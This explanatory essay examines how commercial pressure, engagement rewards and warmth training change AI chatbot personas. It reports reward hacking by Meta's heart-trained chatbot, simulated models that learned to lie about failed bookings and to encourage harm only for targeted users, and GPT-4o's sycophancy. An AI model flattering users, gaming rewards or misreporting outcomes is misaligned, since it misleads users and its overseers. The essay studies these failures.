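# Can an AI persona owned by one company keep a stable character under commercial pressure?

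## What an AI persona is made of, and what it means for it to stay the same

An AI persona is the character that a chatbot presents to its users, including its manner, values and habits of judgement. OpenAI's ChatGPT has one, and so does Anthropic's Claude. Companion apps, sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, offer many more. Each user of Luka's app Replika, for example, has their own companion. Each persona has an owner, the company that controls its model, instructions and availability. Owners need revenue and can change a persona whenever they like. The question is whether its character can stay stable under those conditions.

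The question is pressing because so many people depend on a single owner. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has rolled out a new version to its users within two days. Someone who dislikes the new version can complain or leave, but can rarely keep the old one, because it runs on the owner's machines. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) bases a moral objection to companion apps on this one-sided control.

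### The parts of a persona

Lange points out that the one speaker users seem to be talking to is usually a composite of models, instructions, filters, memory and routing, which the provider can change separately and which different companies sometimes supply. Some of these parts take months to change and others take minutes.

The lowest layer of an AI persona is the underlying model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Only a company that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can alter it. Building a new model is slow, yet the everyday model behind ChatGPT went from GPT-5.1 through 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 to GPT-6 between November 2025 and October 2026. A company that rents its model from a larger company has less control than its users may suppose. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that suppliers change weights, safety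 policies and serving systems behind an unchanged address. A persona built on a rented model can therefore change without its owner doing anything.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the persona. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

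Some owners also write down what the persona should be. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it revised at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it builds into the model during training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the document at more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments), over ten times the length of the published instructions for the Claude model of the time. According to Enterprise AI World, Claude uses the document to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. An owner can edit such a document in an afternoon, but the edit reaches users only when training, or some faster part of the system, applies it.

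The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, is one of those faster parts because changing it requires no training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a new prompt on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. When its April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night and then needed about 24 hours to restore the previous model. Users also have a little control at this level, since they can choose among styles that OpenAI provides. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky" among the options in the GPT-5.1 update.

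Memory feeds facts and past exchanges back into later conversations. Users supply most of its content, but the owner decides what kind of memory exists and who gets it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it gave stronger personalisation to two paid plans first. The owner alone controls the filters that screen messages and replies for forbidden material, and can tighten them without changing the model. Users may see a restriction on one subject as a change of character, as they did when Luka removed sexual roleplay from Replika in 2023.

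Routing decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025), without being able to confirm it, that the router probably sent parts of the same query to different models. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the router learned continuously from signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. A persona that runs on such a system can shift without anyone issuing an update.

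The product built around a model can greatly affect how it behaves. Kirgis and colleagues developed each of fourteen opening messages about conspiracy theories, mania and pseudo-science into a 20-turn conversation, both on ChatGPT's ordinary chat page and through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. With GPT-4o, the chat page produced referrals to outside help 40 times as often as the API. The comparison assumes that both used the same model, which OpenAI's documentation suggests but outsiders cannot check.

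### Tone, values and the individual a user knows

Tone is how a persona speaks, such as warmly, bluntly or playfully. Values are what it reliably does when goals conflict, for example when an honest answer would disappoint the user. The recognisable individual is the companion or assistant that a user has come to know, with a name, a shared history and habits whose absence the user would notice.

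Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Switching ChatGPT from "Friendly" to "Candid" changes its tone but may not affect its values. A persona can also keep its warm phrasing but start agreeing with users' mistakes. This is a form of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Sycophancy is harder to notice than a change in manner. Some of the expert testers who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before release worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

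The individual a user talks to can be replaced even when the conversation history is kept. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so a user could return to a months-old conversation and get the next reply from a different model. A shared name also doesn't guarantee a shared persona. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, subscribers on the main paid plans have talked to GPT-6 Sol since October 2026, while users of the free and cheapest plans have talked to GPT-6 Luna, though both groups call it ChatGPT.

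### Drift, revision and replacement

Unplanned drift is a change that nobody chose to make. The clearest documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces the growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins by the company's models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The source was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score replies with creature words above replies without them. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit also grew in replies that did not use the Nerdy prompt, and model-written text containing it entered the training data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins despite never having a Nerdy setting. A more consequential habit could spread in the same way, from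 a reward for one optional feature to every user of a later model.

Deliberate revision is a change the owner wants. For example, in March 2026 OpenAI re-tuned GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Replacement puts a new model under the old name, and retirement removes the old model. Owners sometimes ease a replacement by keeping the old model available for a while. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

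Real episodes can fall into more than one of these categories. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its two lower settings, because users preferred faster responses. The same update also accidentally shortened the reasoning time at a longer setting, and OpenAI restored that time in February.

Stability is not good in itself. A persona that flatters everyone for years has a stable character. Repairing it means changing it, and users attached to the old version may experience that as a loss. On the ordinary chat page, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 was the better persona by that measure, though still sycophantic, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after an uproar over GPT-5's launch. Judging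 a change means considering whether it improves the persona and why the owner made it, as well as how large it is.

### The kinds of commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is the owner's need to win, keep or charge users, sell advertising, cut costs, or limit legal and reputational risk. A persona that pleases people in the first conversation helps the owner win users, and one that people miss when they stop helps it keep them. Advertising brings in more money when users spend more time with the persona and the owner knows more about them, and it gives advertisers, who are paying, an interest in the answers. The need to cut costs pushes the owner towards smaller models and less reasoning, while legal and reputational risk pushes it towards caution, refusals and referrals to outside help.

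These pressures can conflict. OpenAI's router gave many free users their first access to reasoning models, whose answers are often better, and it could also save money by sending other queries to small models. But reasoning is slow. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that daily use fell, and in December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, making the fastest and cheapest model their default. Liability and retention can also conflict. OpenAI began using reasoning models for conversations that showed acute distress, and in October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. A company interested only in return visits would have little reason to do either.

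Some commercial pressure favours stability. Businesses that build on a model want it to behave next month as it does today, and *Test Before You Deploy* lists what happens when it doesn't: less accurate work, refusals of requests that used to succeed, and output that other software can no longer read. Owners with high ambitions for their persona's character also need revenue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the aim of an honest and caring assistant and presents commercial success as a means to the company's mission. Commercial pressure therefore has no single direction, and an owner that responds to a fall in use one month and a lawsuit the next may push its persona back and forth.

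### Measuring a change between versions

Outsiders can check whether a persona has changed by giving each version the same prompts and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) with the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave 500 fixed prompts to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and had an AI judge compare the replies, trait by trait, with GPT-4o's. They found that ChatGPT's personality was less stable over about a year than Claude's or Gemini's. Most of the traits they tracked, such as verbosity, enthusiasm and the use of bold type, concern tone. Testing values requires questions where the answer that pleases the user differs from the one that serves the user.

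Take an invented example. A tester writes 200 questions, each containing a false belief; in one, the user asks which antibiotic works best against influenza. Before an update the persona corrects the belief in 180 cases, or 90%. Afterwards it does so in 156, or 78%. Chatbots vary from run to run, and 200 questions are only a sample of what people might ask, so the tester compares the 12-point fall with its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves the result:

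√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points

The fall is about 3.3 standard errors. An unchanged persona would produce a gap that large roughly once in a thousand comparisons.

That formula treats the two runs as independent, but they use the same questions, so pairing the answers gives a more precise estimate. If 30 questions went from corrected to uncorrected and 6 went the other way, the standard error drops to 2.9 points and the same fall equals 4.2 standard errors.

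Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds a check borrowed from laboratory practice, which is to test the same version twice. Any gap between the two runs is noise, because the true difference is zero. On one set of questions, Kaplan's repeat runs typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan also states that a change must be at least 2.8 standard errors for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is about 10 points in the unpaired example. That test would miss a real fall of 5 points more often than not. Catching it reliably would take about 800 questions, because halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many.

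Even a large test can miss behavior that appears only under certain model settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, then asked whether it would take extra resources or access for itself. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained on sound advice, but with reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan induced this change deliberately in a small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Still, an owner that cuts reasoning to make replies faster or cheaper might expose tendencies that an earlier test missed.

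An average can also hide changes in particular behaviours. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score did not change, although two of the seven clearly had. A persona could likewise keep correcting errors about medicine but stop correcting users' errors about themselves. Single questions also reveal little about long conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that the total amount of a behaviour in long conversations could be similar even when its timing was very different. A model may also recognise a test and answer it differently from a real user's message. Kaplan found no sign that this had distorted the results but could not rule it out.

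A model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and the balance of good and bad behaviour reversed. A faulty test can also make a persona seem to have changed. Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, a study in which AI models did most of the research, reported zero warmth for GPT-5 and took this as confirmation of users' complaints about its personality. But the GPT-5 replies they scored averaged eight characters, compared with about a thousand for GPT-4o, which looks much more like a failed query than a cold persona.

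Even a sound measurement doesn't show what caused a change. The same 12-point fall in corrections could appear if the owner rewarded agreeable answers to keep subscribers, cut reasoning time to save money, or let a stray training signal spread, as happened with the goblins. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from inside the company about what it rewarded and why.

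## How revenue goals enter training

Owners can't train a persona on revenue directly. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, but a subscriber decides weeks later whether to renew, partly based on the price and what competitors offer. An owner therefore picks a user behaviour, seen during or soon after a conversation, that seems to predict whether users will stay. It trains a reward model to predict that behaviour, adds the model's score to the rewards used in training, and A/B tests the new version on some users. If the results look good, it releases that version to everyone.

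Meta has published the fullest public account of these steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart reactions.

### From a heart to a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and linked to retention, which they defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of their first-day replies had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The comparison accounted for how many messages people sent on the first day, but it can't show that giving hearts makes people stay, because someone who already enjoys talking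 to chatbots may well do both.

Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive one. The model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

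Even before anyone trained on the score, Meta could use it to estimate how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. When Han and colleagues compared ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. The researchers recommend the score as one of several checks before release. An owner that used it only in this way would still push its persona towards whatever earns hearts, by discarding the versions that earn fewer.

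Han and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3 70B and used three reward models. One predicted how helpful paid annotators would find a reply, another detected unsafe replies, and the third predicted hearts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. A penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point. A run took one to two days on 256 processors, so a company of Meta's size can change its persona's manner in less than a week.

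The researchers gave the heart score, which they called "love", a weight of 0 in a baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3 in an aggressive one. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

### What a weight does

An invented example shows why these numbers matter. A user presents a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply explains the flaw and scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for love. A flattering reply praises the plan and scores 0.7, 0.85 and 0.7. If the love weight is *w*, the totals are:

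Candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2*w* = 0.83 + 0.2*w*

Flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7*w* = 0.745 + 0.7*w*

Without the love score, the candid reply scores 0.085 higher. The flattering reply's love score is 0.5 higher, so the two replies tie when *w* is 0.085 / 0.5 = 0.17. The candid reply still scores higher at the moderate weight of 0.1 (0.85 to 0.815), but the flattering reply scores higher at the aggressive weight of 0.3 (0.955 to 0.89), and training then makes flattery more likely.

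The love weight at which the flattering reply wins differs between conversations. If that reply had scored 0.78 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, it would have won at any weight above about 0.03. Even a small weight therefore changes the persona's judgement where the candid reply has only a narrow lead, and a larger weight changes it in more conversations.

This weighted sum simplifies Meta's method. Han and colleagues trained the three objectives on separate sets of prompts, and only one reward model scored each reply. A reply to a love prompt could therefore score well even if it was unhelpful. Training on the other prompts and the penalty for moving too far limited this effect. The researchers suggest that a later system could reward love only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

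### What the heart reward changed

Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The figures for hearts come from this live test, while the helpfulness scores and the rates of unsafe replies come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| Version | Love weight | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Replies containing "bye" |
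|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The increase for the aggressive version is far too large to be due to chance. The increase for the moderate version is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

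Helpfulness fell as the love weight rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but the score's zero point is arbitrary, so the direction is more informative than the percentages. Unsafe replies increased by a little over one percentage point in both versions. One reason may be that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. The paper's introduction presents the 28% gain as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but these figures don't support that claim.

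The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. The replies were no longer than before. People often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The aggressive version of the chatbot learned to close conversations that the user hadn't finished, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

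Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so a reward that its designers expected to affect only style also changed how the persona treated people. In one comparison, the baseline reply to an unhappy user ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher love score left out that question and offered encouragement and a list of resources instead.

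It isn't clear that Meta got much in return. The company chose hearts because they were linked to retention, but the published test measured only hearts. The aggressive version gained 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, which is tiny compared with the 10-percentage-point difference in the retention analysis. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Training on a proxy for revenue can therefore distort a persona without earning its owner a noticeable amount.

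### Earlier experiments with user feedback

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, had tested the effect on retention two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an unchanged chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message and a small reward model chose which one to send. The researchers trained the reward model on what users had done after earlier replies, such as continuing the conversation or pressing a button for a different answer. In tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

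In a 30-day trial with new users, the results depended on the signal used to select replies. Selecting replies that would keep the conversation going made conversations 24% longer and raised retention on day 30 by 12%. Selecting replies that users would not want to replace made conversations only 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. Combining the two signals raised retention by 30%. Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement and ratings, so it is unknown whether the selected replies were also more truthful or more manipulative.

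In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for that kind of harm in simulations. They took small models that already had safety training and rewarded them for approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user hoped it would.

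The same thing happened when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. A change confined to 2% of users shifts an overall average by at most two percentage points, which is less than the noise in a 200-question test. An A/B test that reports averages could miss it too.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' results on standard safety tests. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward bad conduct. The experiments therefore show what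 this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in real products.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A real case occurred the following spring, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model and has since been withdrawn. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Similarly, in the business-plan example, the weights on helpfulness and safety don't fall, but they determine fewer outcomes once love also counts.

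In review, the candidate did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

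The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began the rollback.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't show how much each change contributed. Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the rollback. The earlier one reportedly included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe, tone".

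The company's first response, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account of 2 May went further. OpenAI undertook to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only contrary evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to:

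- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The promise to block launches addresses the failed decision in April because it lets testers' judgement outweigh a model's popularity with users. OpenAI still decides when a problem is serious enough to block a launch. The promise about long-term satisfaction is weaker because a company could count frequent return visits as evidence of satisfaction.

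### How return visits figured in the decision

Return visits did matter to the April release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

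Engineers built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to validate the user and prolonged conversations too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The company went ahead with HH despite the objection because of its performance figures.

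In its own account, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but concentrates on the thumbs-up reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe commercial pressure at two points. User approval shaped the candidates during training, and return visits then helped decide which one was chosen. Removing the thumbs-up reward would have left return visits influencing that choice.

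The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had implicitly included GG when he wrote that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Because the same model provides both the skills and the character, OpenAI couldn't restore an older character without giving up newer skills.

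OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often true. However, a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, OpenAI can't tell from return visits alone whether people find ChatGPT useful or have trouble stopping.

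The pressure came back within months. OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating, and in October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### What users' feedback can teach a model

Owners still have reason to consider what their users want. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot. They also found that love and helpfulness generally went together. Users often gave hearts to answers they thought were correct. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

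Written corrections carry even more information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good replies, such as a reversed cause and effect, and asked two models to improve the replies. Feedback about the error raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. On complaints taken from real conversations, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

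The results for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew what the errors were. For real conversations, the automated grader's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The researchers also set aside about half of the real feedback because it expressed personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe, that shouldn't change the answer for everyone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often missed the benefit. When only the model that had seen the feedback fixed a real complaint, a strong AI judge preferred the corrected reply in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An owner that relied on such judges because it distrusted its users could therefore discard real corrections.

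Feedback is therefore more useful when it reveals more about the reply, as a correction does by identifying an error. A heart shows only that someone was pleased. Chai's experiment is consistent with this. Reward models that steered the chatbot away from replies rated one or two stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while a model that aimed for four stars had no clear effect. Complaints can also mislead, because people sometimes reject true answers they don't like. But an owner that uses feedback to find mistakes puts less pressure on its persona's values than one that trains the persona to win approval.

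### User signals in 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and, as Fortune reported, delayed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he wanted "better use of user signals". The Journal also reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to excerpts ziyunli published in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions that relied heavily on this method showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The Decoder, summarising The Information's report, wrote that engagement measures were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training.

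These are press accounts, partly second-hand, and OpenAI has not published the weights it uses. Its stated aims have moved in the other direction. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 report by the Hungarian technology outlet PCWPlus, described OpenAI as increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong. A company can do both by training on what users prefer and then testing for flattery. The persona's honesty then depends on how good the tests are and whether a bad result stops a release.

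Meta has been more open about its methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them). Meta released the last eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, after week-long A/B tests. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

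The main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Meta used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, the best of which became training examples.

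The twelfth version fit its reward too closely. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, breadth hardly changed, and the use of emojis rose sharply. Meta responded with a rule that this rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The rule protects the engagement figures because it catches versions that score well on the reward model but don't please real users. A version that flattered people and did bring them back would pass, so stopping it would require a separate test of honesty.

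The characters improved in some respects while Meta trained them for engagement. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's written instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, partly because annotators had marked such replies and rewritten some of them. Lecturing and needless refusals also became less common. But the seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. Characters followed the descriptions users had written for them more closely, while Meta continued to change the underlying model.

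## What training for appeal does to honesty and judgement

An owner that wants a friendlier persona would usually like to change its tone but not its values. Meta expected its heart reward to work that way and got a chatbot that asked half as many follow-up questions. Hearts measure approval, though, so that case can't show whether changing tone alone can cause harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested tone more directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to sound warmer and then counted their mistakes.

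### A warmer tone and more wrong answers

The researchers took 1,617 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT chats that users had donated. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, validation and informal language while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The models were GPT-4o and four open models ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion weights. The training did not reward engagement or approval.

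Before and after this training, each model answered 500 questions on trivia, 500 on common misconceptions, 500 on medicine, and 125 that tested whether it would promote disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia, with an average rise of 7.4 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

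The size of the gap depended on what else the user wrote. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points, and it rose to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. So the warm models did worst with people who were upset and mistaken, and a companion app is likely to have many users in that state.

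An owner could easily miss this. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that checked only these results before release would conclude that it had changed only the tone.

The abstract reports a rise in errors of "+10 to +30 percentage points", which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.4. On plain questions, the average rise was below 10 points in all four tests. The article doesn't explain the range, but it most likely describes particular models under particular conditions, such as a weaker model answering a sad user who has stated a false belief. The results for individual models support this, since GPT-4o lost far less accuracy than Qwen-32b. The 7.4-point average is the better estimate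 for an ordinary factual question.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in the university's announcement that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which adds to the confusion. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 percentage points, or 37.5% in relative terms.

The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also made the effect of sadness sound larger. It compared the 11.9-point gap with a 6.8-point baseline and reported that the gap had nearly doubled. The journal version uses the 7.4-point baseline and reports a 60% increase.

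### Whether warmth is to blame

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the extra errors might have had little to do with warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold versions had error rates ranging from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested.

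This is good evidence against the idea that the training process alone caused the errors. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o than for the two open models, because the researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate (in smaller steps) to keep it stable. The warm and cold replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth. Length was one difference, but it explains little of the rise in errors. Warm replies were shorter than the originals, and after adjusting for this the average rise was still 7 points.

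Asking for warmth in a system prompt, instead of training for it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the Oxford conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using the original replies for some copies and warm rewrites for others. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. On school mathematics, Llama's score fell from 39% to 25% after training on the originals but rose to 41% after training on the warm rewrites. On common misconceptions, its score fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long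 chats in the training data and short factual questions in the tests.

Both teams may be right about their own models. The models in the Oxford study mostly kept their mathematical ability, so the losses Shi and colleagues found look like more general damage from training on about ten times as many conversations. The models the Oxford team trained to be cold were also much larger, with at least 32 billion weights. Shi and colleagues don't address in their main argument why cold training didn't damage those models.

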